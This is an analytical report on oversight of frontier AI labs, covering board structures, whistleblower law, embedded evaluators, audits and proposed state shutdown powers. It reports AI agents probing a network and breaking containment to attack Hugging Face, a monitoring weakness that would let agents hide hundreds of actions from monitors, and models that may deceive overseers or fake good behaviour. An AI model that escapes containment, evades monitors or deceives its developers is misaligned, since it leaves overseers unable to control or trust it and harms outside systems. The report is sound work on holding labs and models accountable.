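Anthropic's best defence of founder control is that it protects the company from impatient investors, who can't outvote the founders to get a model released before the next quarterly results. New York City's comptroller, Mark Levine, objects in HeadTopics' *Anthropic’s massive IPO is a stress test for public benefit corporations* that it also leaves the public no way to hold Anthropic accountable through shareholder activism. Delaware law requires the company to report on its public purpose only every other year, and only to shareholders.

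Both are right, because investors and founders pose separate dangers. The structure protects well against investors, but poorly against founders who sincerely misjudge a risk or whose judgement is biased by stakes worth more than $20 billion each. The founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, which reduces the risk of bias but not of sincere misjudgement. The trust's position should improve as they leave, since the Class F share will eventually expire, but Anthropic may make its most dangerous decisions well before then.

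### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI had already shown that a board's legal power can be ineffective in practice. Its board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November 2023. Staff revolted, investors applied pressure, and he returned four days later, while most of the directors who had removed him left. An independent review found that a breakdown in trust, not a dispute about safety, led to the dismissal, according to Stokel-Walker. But a board that can't uphold a dismissal would also have trouble enforcing an unpopular safety decision.

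In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation. The non-profit OpenAI Foundation kept 26% of the shares and the right to appoint and remove every director. The attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed not to object in return for written commitments. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) places the Safety and Security Committee under the foundation and lets the committee require safety measures "up to and including halting the release of models", even if a model passes all of OpenAI's thresholds. A separate contract must give the committee an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security.

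In an ordinary release, an internal advisory group assesses the risks and recommends safeguards, then Altman or someone he designates decides. The committee can intervene and could, for example, hold back a model that has no dangerous new ability but often lies to users about its work. The company's charter requires directors to consider only OpenAI's mission in safety matters, not what a delay would cost shareholders.

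The committee has used its power. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in May 2026 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman that it had formally requested two delays. He also testified that its requests for more data had slowed releases on many other occasions, and that management had not resisted. His testimony appears in a September report by Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by advocacy groups that considers the restructuring a major loss for the public.

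The two delays partly answer criticism from Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen, who told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that non-profit control was "illusory" because the non-profit had never imposed its values on the business. But in the quoted testimony, Kolter doesn't identify the models or say how long they were delayed, so the committee may have blocked something dangerous or only asked for more time to read the results.

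It's also unclear whether the committee's powers would have helped with the Hugging Face breach. Most of the agents ran on a model that OpenAI never meant to release, so there was no launch to halt. But the committee also oversees model development, so it could perhaps have demanded stronger isolation for the tests. OpenAI hasn't published its definition of "safety and security" actions, so outsiders can't tell which actions the approval right covers.

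The committee can use these powers only if it hears about a problem in time. Kolter may attend all the company's board meetings and receives the safety information that goes to its directors. But directors usually learn only what managers think is worth telling them. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier isolation failures. Even the leaders in charge of the July response hadn't heard about some of them.

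The group also found no public evidence that the foundation employs anyone to help the committee, although it has hired people to make grants. Kolter could ask for every log from a hacking test and still have nobody to read them. A few technical staff who answered to him and could question OpenAI's engineers directly would probably help the committee more than another legal power.

Nearly all the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. Ellen Aprill, a tax law scholar, told Stokel-Walker that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". The undertakings therefore require a second director, besides Kolter, to serve only on the foundation's board. OpenAI appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, to this seat in September 2026. He may observe the company's board but not vote.

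OpenAI's arrangement has a clear advantage over the other two because someone outside the company can enforce it. OpenAI must warn California before it materially changes the committee's authority, and a San Francisco court settles disputes. Delaware's attorney general also gets advance notice of significant changes in governance, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Axon's board had only its operating principles, and when the company ignored them, the members could do nothing but leave.

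### The powers side by side

| | Axon's ethics board, 2022 | Anthropic's trust | OpenAI's committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the members | Axon | Trustees elect their successors; the founders helped select the first ones | They come from the foundation's board |
| What they may see | Products at the planning stage | Not public | The chair sees what the company's board sees |
| Whether they may publish | Yes | Not public; no duty to file reports | The undertakings don't mention it |
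| Whether they can stop a product | No | Indirectly, through the directors they elect | Yes |

Axon's board could voice objections but had no power to enforce them. OpenAI's committee can delay a model's release, but the public learned of its two delays only because a lawyer asked about them in court. The committee could easily disclose each formal delay after the model is released, giving the model's name, the dates and the reason. Engineers would then know that the committee sometimes delays releases, and the attorneys general could compare its record with the year's incidents.

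### Staff as a check on the company

Employees usually know about a problem long before a director does. At OpenAI, on-call staff knew on 27 June that agents were probing the network. California's SB 53 requires large developers to let employees who work on critical safety risks report a serious danger anonymously, and to send monthly updates to the person who made the report. Developers must also share the reports and their responses with their officers and directors at least once a quarter, excluding any officer or director whom a report accuses.

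At OpenAI, such a report should reach Kolter too, because he receives the same safety information as the company's board. But a quarter is a long time to wait when agents are already probing the network. Someone who reports anonymously may also be easy to identify if only six people were on call that night.

Staff can also go public together, as they did in July 2026 with the letter "Pacing the Frontier". Many signatories are harder to punish than one, but an employer can still ignore a letter. According to thezvi's reading of Anthropic's S-1, the company will accept embedded evaluators (outside assessors with continuing access) without waiting for other companies, but any further measures have to be industry-wide.

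In 2023, OpenAI's staff forced the return of a chief executive whom the board had dismissed. This showed that employees can change a company's leadership but don't always side with its overseers. They may also have a lot of money at stake. HeadTopics puts the combined holdings of Anthropic's 5,300 employees at about $232 billion, an average of about $44 million each. Individual holdings vary widely, but an employee who wants a launch delayed may be arguing against her own financial interests and those of her colleagues.

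Some people resign instead. Axon's advisers had great effect because nine resigned at once and publicly explained why in detail. A single departure is much harder to interpret. For example, OpenAI's head of safety systems announced days before the attack on Hugging Face that he was leaving. Not For Private Gain cites this among the warning signs, but he may have been worried, tired or interested in another job. A resignation also means that a careful person will be absent when the next decision is made, so it is usually better as a last resort.

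### What legal protection leaves out

SB 53 forbids developers from punishing certain employees for reporting and from using contracts to keep them quiet. An employee who sues must show that her report contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report. If the employee wins, the court can order the company to pay her legal fees.

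However, the protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. It does not cover a salesperson who sees an alarming email, or a contractor's staff, such as Irregular's testers.

To be protected, the employee must also have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the act, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. An engineer who objected to continuing OpenAI's test on 27 June would have struggled to meet the second condition, since California officials didn't count even the later break-in as reportable. An older California law protects workers who report a suspected breach of any law, but the engineer would have had to believe that OpenAI was breaking one.

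Finally, SB 53 protects an employee only if she reports to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a covered colleague with authority to investigate or fix the problem. It doesn't protect reports to journalists or the victim. An employee who had called Hugging Face on 11 July to say "those are our agents" would have done more good than almost anyone else in this affair, but the act would not have protected her. Legislators should extend the protection to reports made to people whose systems or safety are in immediate danger. They could limit this extension to the facts needed to protect those people, so that it doesn't become an excuse to leak trade secrets.

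### People without a seat

The people a system affects seldom have a role in these arrangements. Anthropic's S-1 describes trustees with expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise, and OpenAI's committee consists of directors. A job applicant rejected by a model or a pupil in a school that uses drones can't appoint or question them, however carefully they may consider the public's interests. Anthropic has asked the public for its hardest questions about AI and promised to show its work in answering them. The answers may be useful, but the people asking get no say in decisions.

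Axon's ethics board insisted that the company treat the community, not the police, as its ultimate customer. In response, Axon set up the Community Advisory Coalition, where community leaders gave their views on its products. This was a real change, because police departments buy the equipment but it is used on other people.

There is little sign that the coalition changed any product. In their resignation statement, the ethics board's members listed several decisions they had influenced, but none they credited to the coalition. Axon announced armed drones for schools, a plan that its own experts believed would harm communities of colour and others whom police already watch too closely. The company was willing to bypass a board it had promised to consult, so a group with only a right to share its perspective had little chance of stopping the plan.

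Companies have some reasonable objections to giving such people more power. Community leaders may not represent their neighbours, and a company that shows its plans to dozens of outsiders risks a competitor hearing of them. It's also hard to identify the people affected by a general-purpose model, since it might affect almost anyone. The Palestinians whose calls Unit 8200 reportedly stored on Microsoft's servers would have had little chance of sending a representative to meet the company.

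These difficulties are much smaller for a single product in a particular place. A school considering armed drones knows who its pupils, parents and teachers are. The company could pay a few of them for their time, show them the plan before announcing it, and promise to publish their objections alongside its reply. They could make a difference even without a veto, because a head teacher who had read the parents' objections could decline to buy the drones.

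## Embedded evaluators and audits required by law

A company's own oversight body usually hears about problems from managers, while outside evaluators and auditors can look for themselves if the company lets them in or a law forces it to. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI invited outsiders to work inside their companies, six firms promised the White House they would work with outside auditors, and California officials proposed requiring such checks.

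### Testing a model, auditing a company and working inside it

An evaluator tests a model by giving it tasks and measuring the results. Since GPT-4, OpenAI has let outside groups test early versions of its models. For GPT-5, these groups examined whether the model could hack, deceive its overseers or plan laboratory work. Such tests can reveal an ability that the developer missed, but they reveal almost nothing about whether the developer's staff follow the safety rules.

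An auditor asks for proof that a company met a standard, such as its own safety framework or a law. If the framework requires an executive to approve every restart after an incident, the auditor asks to see the approvals. Testing the model would not reveal a missing approval. But auditors mostly see written records, often months later, and a company with a lax framework can pass easily.

An embedded evaluator works inside the developer with continuing access to its models and records. She can hear about a problem that nobody recorded, or learn of a decision while managers can still change it. On 27 June, for example, OpenAI's on-call staff let the hacking test continue. An outside tester would have learned only that the model was good at hacking, and an auditor might have found the decision in the autumn. An embedded evaluator who could read staff messages might have seen the discussion that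 night and asked why the test was still running. However, an evaluator who works with the engineers every day may start to see things their way.

Outsiders can also review a company's documents without working inside the company. In March METR (2026), the non-profit that helped investigate the Hugging Face breach, reviewed an unredacted Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, which let it comment on what the public version left out. In May METR (2026) found that Anthropic's report on the risks of automated AI research did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because of weaknesses in a survey about the use of Anthropic's models.

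Finding faults in OpenAI's monitoring required much deeper access. METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to the company from 21 July to 11 August. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers found several new weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified the fixes.

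### Four tests of an outside check

A good outside check needs independence, access, freedom to publish and some power to stop a dangerous activity. Independence depends on who chooses the evaluators, who pays them and who can dismiss them. Evaluators should have access to the staff as well as the model and the files. They most need the freedom to publish when their findings are unfavorable.

Anthropic's own list of four conditions for evaluators includes independence, access and freedom to publish, but has expertise instead of the power to stop. Expertise belongs on any such list, because an unskilled evaluator might not notice that a model was faking good behaviour. But an evaluator with no power to stop anything can only persuade or embarrass the company. In ANI's *It doesn't go nearly far enough* (2026), Ted Lieu, a member of the US Congress, welcomed Anthropic's plan for outside evaluators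 but said it would have limited effect if the company couldn't control its models. He asked whether Anthropic would certify that it could turn them off.

It is hard to give evaluators both inside access and independence. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) reserves the term "third-party" for evaluators who have no contract with the provider. By this standard, embedded evaluators are never fully third-party, because companies do not give outsiders a laptop and a pass without a contract. A law could reduce this conflict by requiring companies to admit evaluators they did not choose.

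### What Anthropic lets METR do

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to do the same and give them "employee-like access". But in private negotiations as late as 5 October, both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to anonymous sources in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't asking to approve the full text of reports.

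Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October. Six METR employees received company computers, office space and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic's staff may otherwise talk to them as they would to a colleague working on the same risks.

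METR can publish its assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, and the company can't veto them. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) adds that METR may state publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the missing information. This is a good rule because if METR wrote that Anthropic had cut a page about a failed safeguard for no good reason, the company would have to explain itself.

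METR takes no funding from Anthropic or any other AI company and relies on donors and public bodies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*. It did use free computing credits from OpenAI in the Hugging Face investigation. In August METR announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months, so it could keep operating if a company it had criticised cut off its access.

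Anthropic sorts its evaluators into three tiers with different rights, and only METR is in the highest. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in the lowest tier and needs Anthropic's approval to publish its review of the company's August report on chemical and biological weapons risks. Evaluators in the middle tier get more information than SecureBio and can publish without approval. Anthropic says new evaluators need time to learn how its models work. That may justify limiting their access at first, but it's a poor reason for a veto over publication, since Anthropic could correct their mistakes in a published reply.

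### Why critics call OpenAI's evaluators "somewhat" embedded

OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November, the day California sued it. Their tasks, as described by thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, are quite specific:

- Apollo Research, an AI safety group, is sending a team of six for four months. It will examine whether training encouraged models to work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice if they did.
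- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. It had proposed a broader survey.
- Transluce has six weeks to assess the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests. It can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
- Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will help monitor and debug training runs, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

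Depending on the task, assessors can see unreleased models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. This is much more access than evaluators usually get. But thezvi, who praises the choice of assessors, points out that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which he considers the primary job of an embedded evaluator.

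The limits on talking to staff drew the most criticism. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None of the four can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must bring in OpenAI before any substantive conversation. A month earlier, METR had proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff.

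Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer said that somebody had switched off a monitor for a weekend, the monitor would have left no log to check. If OpenAI then declined to confirm the story, Apollo could publish the refusal and explain how it limited the assessment, but couldn't repeat what the engineer said. The rule protects OpenAI from gossip, but it also removes much of the benefit of having someone inside, because an auditor can already read whatever the company wrote down.

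Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired accused it of walking back Altman's promise. One of them, Tomek Korbak, who had been the technical contact for the Hugging Face investigators, called the promise "an awkward overpromise". According to thezvi, the stated reason for firing them was that they had improperly shared information while working with outsiders on safety. Even if OpenAI was right to fire them, other employees may now be more guarded with the assessors.

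OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It added that assessors can ask to speak to staff who aren't on the list. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable.

The critics are right about the promise of "employee-like access", because an employee can read Slack and talk to a colleague without asking permission. The assessments are still worth having, particularly Apollo's search for signs that models have tried to subvert OpenAI's controls during internal use, because outsiders can't otherwise see the records it relies on.

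It is less clear who pays for this work. According to a summary by the marketing firm Stan Ventures, OpenAI has compensated outside assessors with money or subsidised computing and says that payment never depends on the results. That prevents OpenAI from directly rewarding favourable results, but an assessor hoping for another contract still has a reason to soften its criticism.

### The White House accord

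President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. Each company is to have technical controls, an internal team that checks them, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and a board committee that receives both sets of findings and makes sure the problems are fixed.

The one-page accord does not create a common government-appointed auditor or specify a testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The companies are to develop standards together at regular meetings. Until they do, a company can pick a friendly auditor, give it a narrow question and still claim to have complied.

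Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* reports that nobody can enforce it in court. Microsoft's chief executive attended the ceremony but did not sign. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

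The accord has had some effect, since OpenAI cited it when announcing the November assessments. But Amodei, who signed it, argues that one company breaking its voluntary commitments is enough to endanger the public, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026).

### Audit laws in Illinois and California

Illinois has gone further than the White House with SB 315, which requires large frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year from 2028. Anthropic backed the bill, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*.

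A yearly audit suits practices that change slowly, such as who may approve a restart or how the company handles complaints from staff. It is much less suited to keeping up with new models. OpenAI went from its first warning about GPT-6 Astra to a release in under a month, so the episode could fall between two audits. Developers will also release many more models before the first audit in 2028.

California passed two laws in 2026 to prepare for outside checks on AI systems. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* points out that neither law requires companies to use outside assessors. SB 813 creates a framework for independent verification organisations, which assess the safety and risk of AI systems. AB 1405 creates a state registry of auditors who assess whether systems comply with state law, and sets standards for the auditors' independence, transparency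 and integrity. The registry will be more useful if legislators later make audits compulsory, because they will need a list of qualified auditors.

### California's November recommendations

Governor Gavin Newsom asked for a mandatory system in September, after the summer's escapes. Two years earlier, he had vetoed SB 1047, which would have required outside audits and a way to shut models down. A state agency, advised by the Office of Emergency Services and outside experts, completed its report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, on 16 November, and Newsom presented it two days later.

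Under the recommendations, the state would set baseline standards for safety, security and transparency instead of leaving them to each developer. Companies would have to undergo independent testing and verification throughout training, development and deployment, according to Random Lengths News. Because these checks would start during training, they could have covered the unreleased model behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

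Licensed verification organisations would turn the standards into tests and assess developers continually. They would have sufficient access to the models and give state regulators unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. This would settle much of the dispute over publication, because a company could keep a trade secret from its rivals but not from the regulator. The state would need secure systems to store the findings and staff who could understand them.

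The report also recommends wider incident reporting. Newsom's order had called for ways to include loss-of-control incidents like the summer's hacks, which mostly fall outside SB 53. Officials can't stop a dangerous test if they don't know about it, so the power to order a shutdown depends heavily on these reports.

State officials could order a developer to halt a model if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk that people would lose control of it. For example, if a verifier reported that agents had taken over the machines meant to contain them, the state could issue an order that took effect immediately. The developer could challenge the order and ask a court for a temporary injunction, but it would have to comply in the meantime. Officials would also have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat. If cutting off the agents'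 network access was enough, officials couldn't shut down the version of the model that hospitals were using.

The state would have to lift the order once the imminent danger had passed. The Office of Emergency Services would then investigate and update its safety guidance.

A mistaken order could do a company and its customers great harm before a judge heard the case. The limits on evidence and methods address this risk well, and legislators could add a short deadline for the court hearing. Requiring a judge's approval before any shutdown would be safer for companies but could easily take too long, given that OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face within a week after testing restarted.

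A shutdown order works only if the company can carry it out, and in July OpenAI at first failed to do so. The report therefore sensibly calls for verified containment plans.

Under the report's proposal, the state could also cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its successor without human input. This cap may be the hardest part to enforce. Researchers already use models to write code and run experiments, and an inspector would have to decide when a model had gone from assisting them to designing its successor on its own.

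These recommendations are not binding and need legislation to take effect. California has no power to order such a shutdown today. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so he will not sign or enforce most of what follows.

### Proposals in Washington

The Frontier Act, introduced in the US House of Representatives in July, would also let the government license outside assessors. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that the commerce secretary could suspend a company's AI development if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". On 30 November Amodei called for mandatory testing by government agencies or licensed outsiders, evaluators with employee-like access, and a power to block dangerous training or deployment. He would let states set stricter rules, and companies that complied would still be liable for harm they caused. If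 a clean audit were a defence in court, companies would have a strong reason to look for lenient auditors.

Greg Casar, who wants to ban superintelligent AI permanently, considers this inadequate. "Blog posts are nice. Laws are better," he wrote, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. Casar's ban would also need outside checks, since someone would have to determine whether a model exceeded the limit.

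### How the arrangements compare

| Arrangement | Independence | Access | Freedom to publish | Power to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Good on money, but Anthropic chose METR | Close to that of staff | Strong, with narrow redactions | Only through publicity |
| OpenAI's four assessors | Mixed, because OpenAI chose them and had to agree to each task | Deep but narrow, and short | Partial, with limits on what staff say | Only through publicity |
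| White House accord | Weak, because each company picks its auditor | Left to the company | Left to the company | None for the auditor |
| Illinois SB 315 | Better, because the company can't refuse an audit | Once a year | Unclear | None from the audit itself |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | State standards for auditors | Only if a company hires one | Unclear | None |
| California's recommendations | Good, if the state licenses strictly | From training to deployment | Full findings to regulators | State shutdown orders |

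METR's position at Anthropic is the best of the arrangements already in use, but it depends on Anthropic's continued consent. The only arrangement in the table with real power to stop a model is a proposal.

### Too few auditors

A security consultant quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* says of METR's team, "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He expects them to spend most of their time just keeping up with the documents.

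A rough calculation supports him. If each of the six read for 30 hours a week and spent ten minutes on each transcript, they would read 1,080 transcripts a week. At that rate, they would need about 160 years to read the 9.2 million transcripts in Anthropic's large scan. Evaluators therefore have to read a sample or let a model do most of the reading, as the Hugging Face investigators did.

METR is also working for both Anthropic and OpenAI, and compulsory audits would greatly increase demand for groups like it. Anthropic's lowest tier may help by giving newcomers such as SecureBio some experience. Licensing could attract more firms, but a state that rushed the process might license people who can check paperwork but have never examined a model. It would be better to start with compulsory audits of a few of the largest developers and extend them as more auditors qualify.

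### Auditors who need the company's goodwill

Anthropic compares its arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators place examiners inside large banks. The comparison is a little flattering, because bank examiners work for the government and banks can't choose or remove them. Anthropic admits the parallel is imperfect, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*.

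Evaluators know that they may lose their access if they write a harsh report, as Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters. Financial ties can add to this pressure. Anthropic has chosen Faculty, the AI business of the consultancy Accenture, as an evaluator. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic and Accenture have each committed at least $1 billion to developing new safeguards together. Anthropic's own conditions rule out evaluators that depend on it financially, and it's hard to see how Faculty can be independent of a company in which its owner has such a large interest.

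More than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, signed a letter asking that evaluators control their findings and be protected from retaliation. AB 1405's standards for auditors should also help. But if developers can choose among licensed auditors, the lenient ones will get more work. The simplest fix is for the regulator to assign the auditor and collect the fee from the developer.

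### Trade secrets and stolen keys

Companies worry that an evaluator will take their methods to a rival. According to Reuters, the measures under discussion included having company employees watch the evaluators work and barring evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. The ban is reasonable for individuals, but applying it to whole organisations would make the shortage of auditors much worse. METR instead keeps the work of its team at Anthropic hidden from other METR staff, even those working with the company on other projects.

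*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that evaluators need privacy as well as developers. If a developer can see every question an evaluator asks a model, it can train the next version to answer those questions well. Having one of the developer's employees sit beside the evaluator would make the questions easy to see, and would also discourage other staff from speaking freely.

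Where secrecy is justified, evaluators can at least publish what they were not allowed to see. Canada's AI safety institute, in ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, recommends that evaluators be as transparent as possible by default and give enough detail for readers to judge an evaluation's quality and limits. In the summer pilot at OpenAI, METR and Redwood wrote a 61-page report for the company but agreed to publish only a broad summary. They couldn't independently disclose what OpenAI had removed, though they expect more openness next time.

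Outside access also gives thieves another place to attack. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key for accessing public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they got no sensitive information. An evaluator with access to unreleased models or their weights would be a much more attractive target. During the pilot at OpenAI, both researchers used company devices that never left the building. This is inconvenient, but it lets evaluators examine the most sensitive material without taking a copy off-site.
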